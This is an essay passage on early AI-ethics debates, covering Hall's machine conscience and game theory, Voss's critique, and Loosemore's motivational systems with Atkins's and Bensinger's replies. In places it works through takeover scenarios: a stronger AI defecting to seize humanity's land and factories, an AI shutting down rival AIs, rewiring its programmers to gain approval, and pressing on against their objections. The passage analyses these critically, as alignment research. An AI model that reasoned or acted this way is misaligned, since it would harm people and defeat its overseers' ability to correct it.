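He gave another reason in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007) reports that he compared writing laws for self-improving machines to asking Hammurabi, the Babylonian king, to draft laws covering the Enron scandal. Hall said the laws would have to be abstract and flexible, more like a conscience, which people have long experience of instilling in their children.

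In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the twentieth chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall defined a conscience as the innate moral equipment in a mind's architecture together with an ethic that the mind inherits from its culture. He called an AI without a conscience a superhuman psychopath.

Hall's clearest example was the corporation. He counted corporations and governments as machines because they consist largely of rules that make people act differently than they otherwise would. A corporation has to seek profits and obey the law, but it can also lobby to change the law. According to Hall, it has no "ethical organs" that would eagerly learn the prevailing standards of behaviour and force it to meet them at its own expense. A corporation with a conscience would refuse to poison a river even if it could get a law passed allowing it.

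A machine conscience would therefore have to learn a moral code and make the machine obey it. Hall did not say how to build either ability. He expected the learning to be hard, because researchers had made slow progress in fifty years of trying to make computers understand language. Language models have since learned grammar from examples, without a special faculty for it. They learn moral codes in the same way, but that does not by itself make them obey those codes.

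Hall also wanted to leave out some parts of the human conscience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, ordinary people were willing to inflict what they thought was severe pain because a scientist in a lab coat told them to. Hall thought authority could override their morals because humans evolved to live in a pecking order. He argued that AIs could do without this weakness because markets allocate resources better than a pecking order does. Such a machine would be harder to use for an atrocity, but also harder to switch off if it believed that switching it off was wrong.

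At the Summit, Hall proposed four new laws of robotics. The first three, which don't mention human beings, say that a robot should understand as much as possible, be open source, and understand economics well enough to make good decisions. The fourth is the Boy Scout Law, which requires a robot to be kind, loyal, friendly and obedient, among other things. Hall was presumably half joking, but obedience is an odd requirement for a machine whose conscience is supposed to withstand authority.

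### What a self-improving machine would keep

A conscience is useful only as long as the machine keeps it. Hall took up this problem in a December 2006 lecture, also called *Ethics for Machines*. In his simple model of a mind, a world model predicts the result of each possible action, a utility function scores the predictions, and the machine takes the action with the best score. The machine can improve its world model by doing science, because it can check its predictions against what happens. It has no such test for its utility function, because it can judge a new one only by the old one.

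Hall wanted the utility function to change, however, so that the machine could grow morally without losing what had made it trustworthy. Children begin with a morality of "mine, mine, mine", and we are glad when they grow out of it. A machine that comes to understand the world far better than its builders did may also find that their concepts of good and bad no longer fit what it knows.

Hall's answer was to look for invariants. He used the word more loosely than Yudkowsky did, to mean traits that a machine would tend to keep whether it was redesigning itself or competing with other machines. The idea is similar to Goertzel's attractors. Hall offered no proof that the traits would last.

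One of these traits was love of knowledge. Hall argued that a machine would always want to understand more because knowledge would help it achieve whatever goals it had. A long planning horizon was useful for the same reason. He also listed self-interest, because once AIs help to design the next generation, those that promote their own ideas will have more influence on it. Hall thought self-interest could be an advantage, since a machine that cares what happens to it has a reason not to provoke others. The remaining invariants were an ability to guarantee one's own trustworthiness and an understanding of how cooperation evolves.

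A machine might well keep all of these, but most of them would be just as useful to a machine with terrible goals. Someone who wants to eradicate malaria and someone who wants to spread it both need to know about mosquitoes. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew a much more alarming conclusion from a similar list of useful traits. Hall's optimism also depends on the claim that a self-interested machine with enough knowledge and foresight will find it best to behave well.

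### Why more intelligence might mean more honesty

Early chess programs searched only a few moves ahead. Such a program might take a pawn with its queen because its search ended just before the move on which it would lose the queen. Programmers called this the horizon effect. Hall thought cheating was often the same kind of mistake, in which the cheat takes an immediate gain without being able to foresee the harm that will follow.

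An AI may live for a very long time, which gives others more time to discover its fraud. If a fraud has a 1% chance of being discovered each year, a person has about a 74% chance of getting away with it for thirty years, while a machine has less than a 1% chance of getting away with it for five hundred. Hall expected cheating to be riskier still in a world full of other intelligent minds. Even an AI that could not predict exactly how others would catch it might learn from experience that honesty is the best policy.

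He drew further support from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments between programs that played the prisoner's dilemma. In one common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. Yet when Axelrod let successful programs multiply, cooperative ones took over.

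A longer game shows how this can happen. One successful program, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, two such programs earn 30 points each, while two constant cheats earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat program that meets a constant cheat loses the first round and then cheats back, so it earns 9. In a population almost entirely of cheats, which score about 10, tit for tat therefore does better if it plays more than about 5% of its games against other tit-for-tat programs. A program that always cooperates earns nothing from the cheats.

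Hall called the progression he saw in these experiments the moral ladder. The strategy that succeeds at each stage is often slightly nicer than the population around it, but the much nicer strategies that succeed later would do very badly if they appeared too soon. An AI that understood this would try to be a little nicer than its neighbours and look for others like itself. To win their trust, it could publish the source code of its utility function. It would also have to show that it was really running that code, which could be harder.

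The ladder is a problem for anyone who wants to build an exceptionally virtuous machine. Hall expected corporate AIs to be aggressive, opportunistic and selfish, and military ones to have equally disturbing motives. A very kind AI among them might do badly unless it could quickly find others like it.

In *Beyond AI*, Hall predicted that AIs would eventually reach what he called hyperhuman morality. Human genes have changed very little in forty thousand years, but people who once lived in small warring tribes now live fairly peacefully in societies that span continents. He attributed this improvement mostly to people becoming smarter as ideas accumulated over many generations. AIs could absorb everything people have written about ethics, game theory and history, and might directly inherit one another's experience. They could also start out nice and learn selfishness only if they needed it,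 whereas he thought human children start out ready for the nastiest surroundings they might face. AIs would have no sexual jealousy and would not need a thirst for revenge, which evolved in humans partly to deter attackers and is less necessary now that there are police.

Hall pointed to the tendency of career criminals to have low IQs as evidence that intelligence favours morality. Peter (2007), in a review of *Beyond AI* on his Bayesian Investor Blog, replied that this is reassuring only if the number of criminals is what matters, since one fairly smart criminal, such as Mao, can do enormous harm. The correlation is also hard to apply to machines, because nearly everyone in the data was born with the moral faculty that Hall described. At best, the data show what intelligence does in minds that have this faculty, and they provide very little evidence about a clever mind that lacks it.

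### When one side is much stronger

Axelrod's players are equals, and either can punish the other. To see how much this matters, suppose that two parties play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. Each gives a point in the next round w times the value of a point in this one, where w is below 1. If one of them cheats, cooperation ends for good and both get 1 point a round from then on. Cooperating for ever is worth

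3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w),

and cheating now is worth

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w).

Cooperation is worthwhile if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2. The players will therefore cooperate if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. This supports Hall's claim about planning horizons, since a player who cares more about the future has more reason to be honest.

Suppose one player is a powerful AI and the other is humanity. If relations break down, the AI can take over our land and factories and run them itself, so it gets P points a round, where P is more than 1. The AI then does at least as well by cooperating only when w is at least 2 / (5 − P).

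| What the AI earns each round after a breakdown | Weight the next round must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |

If the AI can earn 4 points a round without us, cooperation pays only if it values the next round at least twice as much as the present one, which is impossible for any w below 1. Planning further ahead encourages honesty between equals, but it gives a much stronger party more reason to end the relationship. If w is 0.5, the AI gains 3 points in present value by cheating. If w is 0.9, it gains 11, because it gives more weight to the later rounds, in which it does better without us.

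Hall warned in *Beyond AI* that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure towards cooperation. But he also called the idea of a single AI taking over the world by its own efforts "ludicrous", and Peter thought he had dismissed the risk thoughtlessly. If some AIs improved faster than others for long enough, Peter wrote, most of the book's discussion of ethics would become irrelevant. He thought it was not obvious whether the Neanderthals would have fared better if they had learned to trade with humans.

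Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, also worried about inequality. He thought of ethics as a social contract that depends on people having roughly equal intelligence, and he expected intelligent machines to end that equality. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives instead of relying on the contract to restrain them.

In the book, Hall replied with comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You give him twelve widgets for all eight doohickeys. Without the trade, you would have needed an extra half-hour to make everything you end up with,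 and Joe would have needed an extra four hours.

The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee Joe's safety. If you became a hundred times faster at both jobs, the same trade would save you only 18 seconds, and you might then prefer to have Joe's workshop. Comparative advantage shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but it doesn't rule out that robbing him is better still. Hall gave the reason in his own list of bad news, where he wrote that unless two agents have identical goals, each can further its goals more by using a resource itself than by leaving it to the other.

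He might answer that invading a rich society destroys most of what the invader wants. According to the World Bank figures he quoted, natural resources make up only 2% of wealth in rich countries, and about four-fifths consists of things like people's skills and institutions. This is a good argument against invasion by people, who need those skills and institutions themselves. An AI that could do every human job better would have much less use for them, and might want the land and materials most.

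A more promising answer relies on other AIs. Hall joked that a hyperhuman AI, like an 800-pound gorilla, would do whatever it wanted except when it had to deal with other AIs. Suppose the powerful AI also earns R points a round by trading with its equals, who will stop dealing with it if it betrays humanity. The required weight becomes 2 / (1 + R), which is 0.5 again if R is 3. Humans would then be safe even if they couldn't defend themselves, as long as the other AIs cared how the first one treated humans. But they might punish only AIs that cheat other AIs, just as human societies have often enforced honesty among citizens while allowing them to own slaves.

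Hall could also appeal to the AI's self-interest. He expected AIs to create machines smarter than themselves, so a powerful AI might one day be the weaker party. He quoted a rule that the novelist Vernor Vinge attributed to the statistician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." An AI that expected its successors to learn from its example would have some reason to treat humans well, though that reason would largely disappear if it could design them to be loyal.

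Finally, Hall did not expect such inequality to arise quickly. He estimated that about ten years would probably pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than humans. An AI as good as a human computer scientist would add only one researcher to a large field. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That forecast was poor, since programming was one of the first skilled jobs AI did well. A slow and even takeoff mainly prevents one AI from dominating the others, and all of them could still become much stronger than we are.

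### Building a conscience or waiting for one

Hall thought that people should build a conscience into AI, but that AIs would eventually evolve consciences even if people did not. He imagined many societies of AIs, most of which would die out because their poor ethics made them waste too much time fighting one another. After many civilizations had risen and fallen, those that had happened to acquire sound morals would prosper. "Personally I don't want to wait", he wrote. Humans would benefit only if they survived all the earlier failures.

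Hall wrote that evolution would apply to AIs whether or not we wanted it to, although Anthony Berglas complained in a Goodreads review of *Beyond AI* that Hall had missed the effect of natural selection on their morals. But Hall expected too much from evolution. Selection between societies requires many societies, so it could not improve the morals of one that had already taken over. Hall had noticed something similar in human history, suggesting that once a culture is dominant, selection no longer weeds out harmful changes to its moral code, and these may eventually undermine it.

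Even a successful AI society might not include us in its morality. Hall thought evolved moral codes tend to become more inclusive because groups that can unify their codes gain in trade and security. He expected this only if competition for resources is not too great. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that the standard evolutionary explanation of morality cannot account for the strongly inclusive parts of modern human morality. They also reject the pessimistic conclusion that humans cannot be this inclusive. People can come to care about outsiders who have nothing to offer them, but if selection between groups doesn't explain why, there is little reason to expect such selection to produce the same concern in machines.

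The case for building a conscience is stronger. A conscience makes an agent stay loyal even when it would gain by cheating, so the unequal game does not show that a built-in conscience would fail. But the game does undermine Hall's reason for thinking that an AI would keep its conscience. He expected smart machines to see that they needed morality among themselves and to thank us for it. In the unequal game, an AI with w at 0.9 gives up 11 points by being loyal to us, and if it cared only about points, it would have no reason to be grateful.

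A machine would have a better reason to keep its conscience if it already cared about humans for their own sake. It would judge any new goals by its existing ones, so it would refuse to give up that concern. Hall's lecture presented this resistance to change as an obstacle to moral growth, but it could protect people from a machine that no longer needed them. The protection would work only if the conscience was part of the machine's goals rather than a restraint on them.

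In *Beyond AI* Hall moved somewhat in the opposite direction. He wrote that AIs should have less need for the mechanism by which morality overrides common sense, because they would see further and understand more. Their good behaviour would then depend more on calculation. That might be enough among equals, but if the calculation ever went against human interests, humans would lose the protection they need most.

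### Voss's critique

Peter Voss, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute like Hall, attacked the original essay in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, a short notice that the institute published. He accused Hall of using vague and shifting definitions, being confused about duty, and mixing up description and prescription. His most specific charge was that Hall had neither clearly defined nor justified his underlying aim, which Voss called "group dynamism".

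This charge is fair. Hall wrote that his theory identified the general good with the "fitness or dynamism of the society". A society can be dynamic because it cures diseases or because it conquers its neighbours, and the theory does not explain why only curing diseases should count as good. Hall also suggested that it is probably moral for corporations to exist, since Western societies with corporations have been more dynamic than others. This is evidence that corporations may help a society grow, but not that the growth is good for the people in it or for anyone outside it.

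Voss also objected to Hall's view that morality can't be derived by reason. Hall had argued that humans are built to follow rules rather than to make general moral calculations, and that inherited codes contain knowledge their followers lack. These arguments give people reason to be modest about their own reasoning, but they apply less well to a machine that can calculate consequences better than any human. Hall's stronger point was that any such derivation depends on its starting assumptions. He asked, for example, whether Kant's categorical imperative would allow a universal law that everyone must put redheaded white males first. A rational ethics needs some way to rule out such a law, and an intelligent machine with unusual goals might not accept ours.

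Voss also complained that Hall condemned self-interest and failed to recognise how important high-level intelligence and consciousness are to morality. He sketched an alternative in his essay *Ethics for Transhumans*. Hall does not seem to have answered him directly, but his later work came closer to Voss on some of these points. In 2000 Hall described morality mainly as a check on self-interest. By 2006 he counted self-interest among the traits that would keep a machine moral, and in *Beyond AI* he wrote that ethics and science are, in a surprisingly strong sense, the same thing. This gave intelligence the larger role Voss wanted. It also made the theory more vulnerable to the problem of unequal power, because enlightened self-interest, unlike a conscience that overrides self-interest, often can't protect someone who has nothing to offer.

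### A duty to build our moral superiors

Hall ended the 2000 essay by arguing that if we can create machines that surpass us morally as well as intellectually, we have a duty to do so. He wrote that whatever we value, including the arts, the sciences and the Earth's biosphere, would be "better cared for by, *more valued by*, our moral superiors". He thought it arrogant to assume that nothing could be morally better than humans. He called building superhuman sociopaths "a blatantly stupid thing to do", and in his argument the duty applies only if the machines would be better than us.

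He supported this with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know their place in it. Hall imagined adding wise and sensitive robotic demigods to an entirely human world. He argued that anyone choosing from behind this veil of ignorance should prefer the new world, because they might be a demigod and because the demigods would make life better for everyone else.

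The argument works if the demigods help humans, but Hall's way of choosing a society does not ensure that they would. Rawls thought people should choose the society whose worst position is best. Hall considered this a mistake and preferred to compare the average value of all positions. Suppose a society contains eight billion humans and a trillion machine minds, or 125 machines for every human. By Hall's measure, a change would be worth making if each machine gained one unit of benefit and each human lost 124. Rawls's rule would protect whoever was worst off, which in such a society might well be humans.

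Hall expected superior minds to discard any ethical theory that was "obviously rigged for our benefit". He may be right, but an ethics without that bias may not benefit us. For example, a morally superior mind could care for the biosphere and decide that it would be healthier with far fewer people.

Patrick Tucker, who reviewed *Beyond AI* for *The Futurist*, doubted that an advanced AI would keep its creators' interests. He compared it to a wild animal raised in captivity that later returns to its instincts, and summed up Hall's response as "trust the gorilla". That summary leaves out Hall's main proposal, which was to give the AI a conscience before it matured. But Tucker was right that people would eventually have to trust the AI, since Hall proposed no way to overrule a machine whose conscience had gone wrong.

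By 2007 Hall was less sure that humans would like living with AIs superior to them. If we turned out to be the most selfish and least honest of all thinking creatures, he wrote, AIs might refuse to deal with us, and "we would deserve it". He hoped that they would teach us to be better and that many people, maybe even most, would work hard enough to earn their company, but he did not say what would happen to the rest.

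## Loosemore's motivational system

Hall wanted machines to have a conscience but did not say how to build one. Loosemore was more specific, placing it in the motivational system, which lies beneath the intellect and makes some things feel worth doing. He thought that if builders got this system right, the intellect could safely become far more powerful than ours.

Loosemore defended this idea for about ten years, but his reasons changed. In 2005 he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would choose good motives for itself. By 2011 he was arguing that a machine that started with good motives would keep them.

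### Motives and goals

In October 2005 Loosemore told the SL4 mailing list that his kind of AI would have a motivational system "distinct from the immediate goal stack". A goal stack is a list of current goals, with each large goal above the smaller ones that serve it. A woman cooking for her children has goals such as boiling water and chopping onions. If the cooker breaks, she drops these goals and orders a pizza, but the affection that made her want to feed the children hasn't changed, and she never had to put it into words.

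Loosemore distrusted stated goals, such as Friendliness, the top goal in Yudkowsky's design. He argued on the AGI list that a machine can follow an explicit goal as narrow as putting one block on top of another, but that a goal such as "improve yourself" can mean almost anything, so the machine's behaviour will depend on how it happens to interpret the words. A motive, by contrast, is only a tendency, in the way that most people try to improve themselves to some extent without becoming obsessed with it.

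Loosemore gave no argument in 2005 for this division between motives and intellect, and in October of that year Wilson replied that nobody knew how neatly the human brain separates the two. Wilson also thought Loosemore had left the hardest problem unsolved, since someone would still have to design a motivational system that was both stable and Friendly. Research on human biases had already convinced Wilson that a human-like mind was a bad place to start.

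The division still has supporters. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* describes the human brain as combining large-scale learning algorithms, such as those in the cortex, with specific reflexes that evolved in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Innate drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good. This resembles Loosemore's picture, but the series treats how to use such an algorithm safely as an open technical problem, much as Wilson did.

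### An AI that chooses its own motives

On 17 August 2005, Loosemore asked SL4 readers to imagine a new AI whose builders gave it curiosity as its only motive, with no morality or compassion. It reads widely and eventually finds an account of how motivational systems work in humans and machines. Unlike a human, it can look at its own blueprint.

The AI notices that it enjoys being curious, and that the enjoyment comes from a module its designers installed. It then wonders what other pleasures would be like. Loosemore insisted that this is speculation, not desire, since the AI has no module that could make it want to be compassionate. But it could build such a module, or one that made producing paperclips "the most exquisitely joyous activity in all creation". It therefore asks what it would like to enjoy, rather than what it already enjoys.

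Loosemore thought the possible motives were either convergent or divergent, like infinite series. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … converges because its total never exceeds 2, while 1 + 1 + 1 + … diverges because its total grows without limit. He called a love of paperclips or of axe-murdering divergent. Such a motive might take over the AI so completely that it eventually destroyed all sentient life, perhaps by accident. Compassion for sentient beings is convergent because it limits all the AI's later experiments with its own motives. The AI can't avoid the choice by staying neutral, since having no morality sets no limits either.

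He expected the AI to lean towards compassion. It would know that sentient beings are fragile and extraordinarily rare, and that its own thoughts and feelings came from those before it, so it would side with them. He wrote only that, "with no criteria either way", the AI would be slightly inclined to make the convergent choice, and he did not consider this a law of nature. He still thought the moment of choice would be the turning point in the history of the solar system, and he asked the list for help in predicting what the AI would think.

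Loosemore meant the argument to cover badly made machines too. He thought an AI that started with violent motives would come to understand them and see that it could switch them off. If it never reached that understanding, he thought, it would never become superintelligent either, and would thrash around the laboratory until somebody shut it down.

Loosemore also considered that a second AI might make the opposite choice. He thought the first AI would prevent this by shutting down all its rivals until it could redesign their motives. A compassionate AI would therefore begin by taking control of every other advanced AI. Everyone would have to live with the first AI's decision, which Loosemore thought rested on a slight inclination.

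### Atkins's objection

Brian Atkins, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, did not think that understanding a motive would make an AI want to change it. He argued that an AI's desires come from its goal system. He asked exactly where, as the software ran, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would decide to override that goal. He answered that it would not, "because that isn't what it wants".

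Loosemore replied with an example from his own life. Under stress, he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, then regretted it. He would have permanently switched off the part of his mind that produced the anger if he could. He wrote that this desire "came from pure self-knowledge", not from a new motive he had developed.

But Loosemore presumably already had the motive he needed, love for his son. Through self-knowledge, he realized that his anger was hurting someone he cared about. A man with the same self-knowledge who enjoyed frightening children might decide to keep the anger, or to make it worse. The example shows that one motive can lead a person to reject another, but not that a person can reject a motive without having any other.

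The curious AI has only one motive, so it has nothing like a father's love with which to judge its curiosity. But Loosemore's case is stronger here than it was for his anger, because curiosity itself might lead the AI to experiment, as someone may try an unfamiliar food to find out what it tastes like. Loosemore later made a similar point on the AGI list, describing a preference he had no wish to lose but could imagine rewiring as an experiment. Another member replied that a strong goal of exploring and learning can outweigh a weak preference, so the machine would still be following its goals.

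Curiosity might explain why an AI would try out new motives, but it gives the AI no particular reason to choose compassion. A very curious AI could reject an obsession with paperclips because the obsession would leave no time for research. It could also reject compassion, because being compassionate would mean giving up many interesting experiments.

An AI that could choose its motives might also soon freeze them, a danger Yudkowsky had raised in 2002. A contributor to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argues that even an agent whose goals keep changing has a reason to freeze them, because its earlier and later selves would disagree only about which goals to make permanent. On this view, Loosemore's AI would have a reason to keep whichever motives it had when it gained the power to choose, rather than calmly compare all possible motives as he imagined.

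### From no criteria to compassion

Even if the AI could step back from all its motives, Loosemore's conclusion wouldn't follow. With no criteria, it would have no reason to prefer one class of motives to the other, so if it did prefer compassion, it must still have some criterion.

Loosemore suggested that the AI would side with sentient beings because its mind came from them. Any intelligent AI could learn that fact, but the conclusion that it should therefore be loyal to them depends on a value. The rarity of sentient beings raises the same problem. Some diseases are also rare, and that is no reason to protect them. The AI would have to care about rare things, or at least rare things of this sort, before their rarity could influence its choice.

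The division into convergent and divergent motives also assumes what Loosemore was trying to show. He sorted motives by whether they put sentient life at risk. An AI could just as easily sort them by whether they put the supply of paperclips at risk. Compassion would then be divergent, because a compassionate AI might someday help people instead of making paperclips. An AI with no criteria has no reason to choose Loosemore's way of sorting motives over any other.

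Two minds can reason well and reach the same beliefs but still want different things, and people on SL4 made this general point at the time. In August 2006 Tennessee Leeuwenburg asked whether a perfect method of reasoning would lead every AGI that used it to the same conclusion. Anissimov (2006), in *What would an AGI be interested in?*, had argued that no goal is meaningful in itself, and that a goal appeals only to minds with a particular structure.

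One could try to rescue the argument by appealing to caution. The AI does not know what it will want later, and it may not be able to bring sentient life back after destroying it, so it might keep us in case it comes to value us. Even without compassion, a curious AI might well want to keep its options open.

But keeping the option open might not require keeping people alive. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that it will one day care about humans, in which case having them would be worth 100 units to it. The option is then worth 5 units. If keeping humanity alive takes resources worth 2 units, the AI gains 3. Suppose also that a detailed record of our genes, brains and cultures would take resources worth 0.1 units and preserve nine-tenths of the option's value. The AI would gain 4.4 units by keeping only the record, so it would do that and use our resources for something else. I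 made these numbers up, but a more capable AI would probably be better at making such records.

Loosemore's argument protects humans even less than this suggests, because he counted the AI itself as a sentient being. An AI that wanted only to avoid destroying all sentience could therefore kill every human, as long as it survived. He said the AI would install a module that he called compassion, but the danger he described would justify something much narrower.

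For a builder, the practical lesson is to put compassion in from the start. Loosemore's later proposal did this.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore (2011), in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, described the thinking part of the human mind as a swarm of simple agents, each adjusting itself to fit its neighbours. He called this process weak constraint relaxation. A weak constraint is a mild preference that other constraints can outweigh. Suppose someone reading a smudged menu can't tell whether a word is "soup" or "soap". The word before it is "tomato", it appears under "starters", and restaurants rarely sell soap. Any one of these clues could mislead, but together they identify the word as "soup".

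Signals from the eyes and other senses hold some of the agents in place, and the rest settle around them. The motivational system influences the swarm in a similar way. It is a diffuse collection of agents that push the mind to want certain things and to pursue them in ways that fit its other motives. Loosemore argued that if the system starts out broadly empathic towards humans, a bizarre new motive would violate too many constraints to take hold, and the mind would always settle back towards the same large attractor.

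Loosemore did not think humans were safe. In his view, evolution gave us altruistic and empathic modules, but also selfish and aggressive ones, because our species had to fight its way to the top. He thought an AGI would not need the nasty modules and would be "an altruistic saint" without them.

Loosemore claimed that such an AGI would be safe in three ways. It would develop only ideas consistent with wanting to help humans. If it redesigned itself, it would keep its motives consistent with the original ones, so its values would not drift. Random damage would also be very unlikely to make it violent. He compared the chance of a cosmic ray giving the AGI working violent motives to the chance of one giving a person a fully functional third arm.

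The claim about redesign reverses his position of 2005, when he told Atkins that an AI's final motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". In 2011 he held that the starting motives determined nearly everything. The two positions could be consistent if a single bare motive is easy to abandon but thousands of connected ones are not. In that case, a violent AI with thousands of connected motives would also be stable, and would not switch off its violence as he had promised.

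Using many constraints is attractive because it can make errors much less likely. Suppose a single rule for judging whether a plan is acceptable is wrong 10% of the time. If the decision instead follows the majority of 101 constraints, each wrong 10% of the time and independently of the others, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion trillion.

Almost all of that improvement depends on the constraints being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something corrupts most of them at once, such as a prejudice shared by all the AGI's teachers. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at least about 1%, and adding another thousand constraints with the same weakness won't reduce it. When Loosemore defended the idea on LessWrong, a reader doubted that the errors would be uncorrelated. Loosemore replied that the constraints in such systems are small and extremely independent,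 so a belief that clashes badly with the rest rarely survives.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2011 description of the constraints as "mutually-reinforcing". Constraints that support one another can also support a shared mistake, and an attractor will keep a mind's motives in place whether they are good or bad. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may have hundreds of beliefs that fit together well, so contradicting one of them achieves little.

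Removing selfishness and aggression may also be harder than Loosemore suggested. If motives reinforce one another, removing some could change the rest. For example, a parent's love for a child and fury at someone who threatens that child may depend on many of the same mechanisms.

The cosmic ray argument is convincing for random damage. In a machine that maximises one number, a single misplaced minus sign could make it rank the worst outcome as the best, and no comparable accident would reverse thousands of separate constraints. But not all errors are random. Image-recognition networks also combine many weak influences, and researchers have repeatedly made them mistake one object for another by changing many pixels very slightly in a chosen pattern, though each change is harmless by itself. A person trying to corrupt an AGI could look for such patterns, and so could an AGI searching for a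 plan that satisfies its own constraints.

A member of the AGI list raised a related worry about Loosemore's design. He argued that any set of urges and constraints is equivalent to a single utility function that adds them up with suitable weights. An AGI that worked out this function and tried to maximise it might find an outcome that scored very well on most of the constraints and terribly on the few that mattered most. Loosemore would presumably answer that self-improvement is only a tendency in such a mind, so it would not push any one measure to the limit.

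*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers some support for that answer. It accepts that alien motives are dangerous in a system that pursues long-term aims as hard as it can, and that human-like motives with even small flaws may be too, but it argues that people don't need to build such systems. If that is right, an AI's motives may not have to be especially human, but the restraint Loosemore hoped to get from weak constraints becomes very important.

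### The nanny with the dopamine drip

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that a powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that this and similar scenarios make no sense.

The AI's goal in the story is to make people happy. It learns that dopamine is associated with pleasure and that dopamine drips are cheaper than giving billions of people friends, interesting work and good health, so it plans to put everyone on a drip and carries on when they object. Loosemore found it absurd that an AI could be too intelligent for anyone to stop and yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently opposed. If a person suggested the same thing, we would question their sanity.

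Loosemore blamed the scenario on the kind of AI assumed in it, which he called a Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as statements in symbols with clear meanings and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. His alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, applies weak constraints to both thought and motivation. In such an AI, the plan for the drip would conflict with everything it knew about consent, fear, friendship and what people say they want. Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion of the other kind, human beings, already existed. The record of humans with absolute power, however, gives some reason to doubt that this kind of intelligence is safe.

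Loosemore thought the logical AI would also have to accept what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which says that it never doubts a conclusion it has reached. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and its searches stop before covering every possibility. If its programmers told it that the plan for the drip resulted from a design error, Loosemore wrote, the scenario would work only if the AI replied "I don't care". He expected it to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm system, which would make it safe. In a revised version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he said only that the change would make it less unstable and "(probably) safer".

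Whether the AI should listen to its programmers depends on its goal. Suppose its goal is to give people what the programmers meant by happiness, and it is 90% sure that they meant pleasure of any kind, including the kind that comes from a drip. If they did, there is a 1% chance that they would protest against the plan. If they did not, there is a 99% chance. They protest. The probability that they meant pleasure of any kind falls to

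(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08,

and the AI should abandon the plan.

Now suppose its goal is simply to raise dopamine. It scores the drip at 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and scores leaving people alone at 40. Because it knows its reasoning is fallible, it puts the chance that the drip works at only 95%. The drip's expected score is then 95, still well above 40. The programmers' protest is strong evidence that they wanted something else, but little evidence about whether drips raise dopamine. The AI can therefore admit that it might be wrong, understand exactly why its programmers are upset, and go ahead without contradicting itself.

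Loosemore was right that a fallible AI should be open to correction about facts. Such an AI might even rebuild its reasoning as he recommended, but it could do so to deliver dopamine more reliably.

### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

Rob Bensinger had made this objection on LessWrong in 2013, in reply to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. Loosemore had written that a machine too confused to distinguish pleasing people from drugging them would also fail to understand that a million amps would fry its circuits, so it could never become dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what we meant, but he thought Loosemore had overlooked the possibility that it would not care.

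Bensinger replied that telling the AI to do what we mean doesn't solve the problem, because programmers would have to write that instruction into the seed AI before it is intelligent enough to know what we mean by it. The superintelligence could later explain how they should have written the code, but by then it would already have the goals they gave it. They also can't tell the seed AI to become Friendly once it understands Friendliness, because they would have to give it a test for recognising Friendliness, and it would pursue whatever passed the test. Bensinger accepted that a machine that truly cared about its programmers' intentions could correct their mistakes, but he said that anyone who knew how to build one would already have solved the problem of Friendly AI.

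Loosemore did not mention Bensinger in the 2014 paper, but his discussion of "I don't care" comes close to answering him. He denied assuming that an AI would share human values and asked only that it be logically consistent. This doesn't meet Bensinger's objection, because an AI can consistently want dopamine while knowing that its makers wanted something else.

Loosemore's better answer was what he called checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky also thought such code was an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to keep its programmers satisfied might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. That is a fair reply if the AI has to get permission for every action,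 but a weaker one if its goal is to obtain approval, because rewiring the programmers is then an efficient way to obtain it. Builders would still need to make the AI care about getting permission honestly.

In the LessWrong discussion of the revised essay, Loosemore said the AI would connect its concept of friendliness to its concepts of harm, deception and manipulation rather than depend on one rule about approval. Tricking or rewiring the programmers would therefore violate a vast number of constraints at once. He also planned to raise the AGI from infancy to adulthood, keeping its motives in step with its growing understanding and watching for deviations.

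Loosemore's motivational system is his best reply to Bensinger. If the AGI's motives grow along with its concepts, nobody has to define Friendliness in full for a seed AI that can't yet understand it. An infant AGI could begin with a simple attachment to the people around it, and come to care about their freedom or dignity as it learned what those were. But the attachment has to be there from the start and extend to each new concept as the AGI's teachers intend. Loosemore relied on them to notice if it didn't, while the AGI was still young enough to correct.

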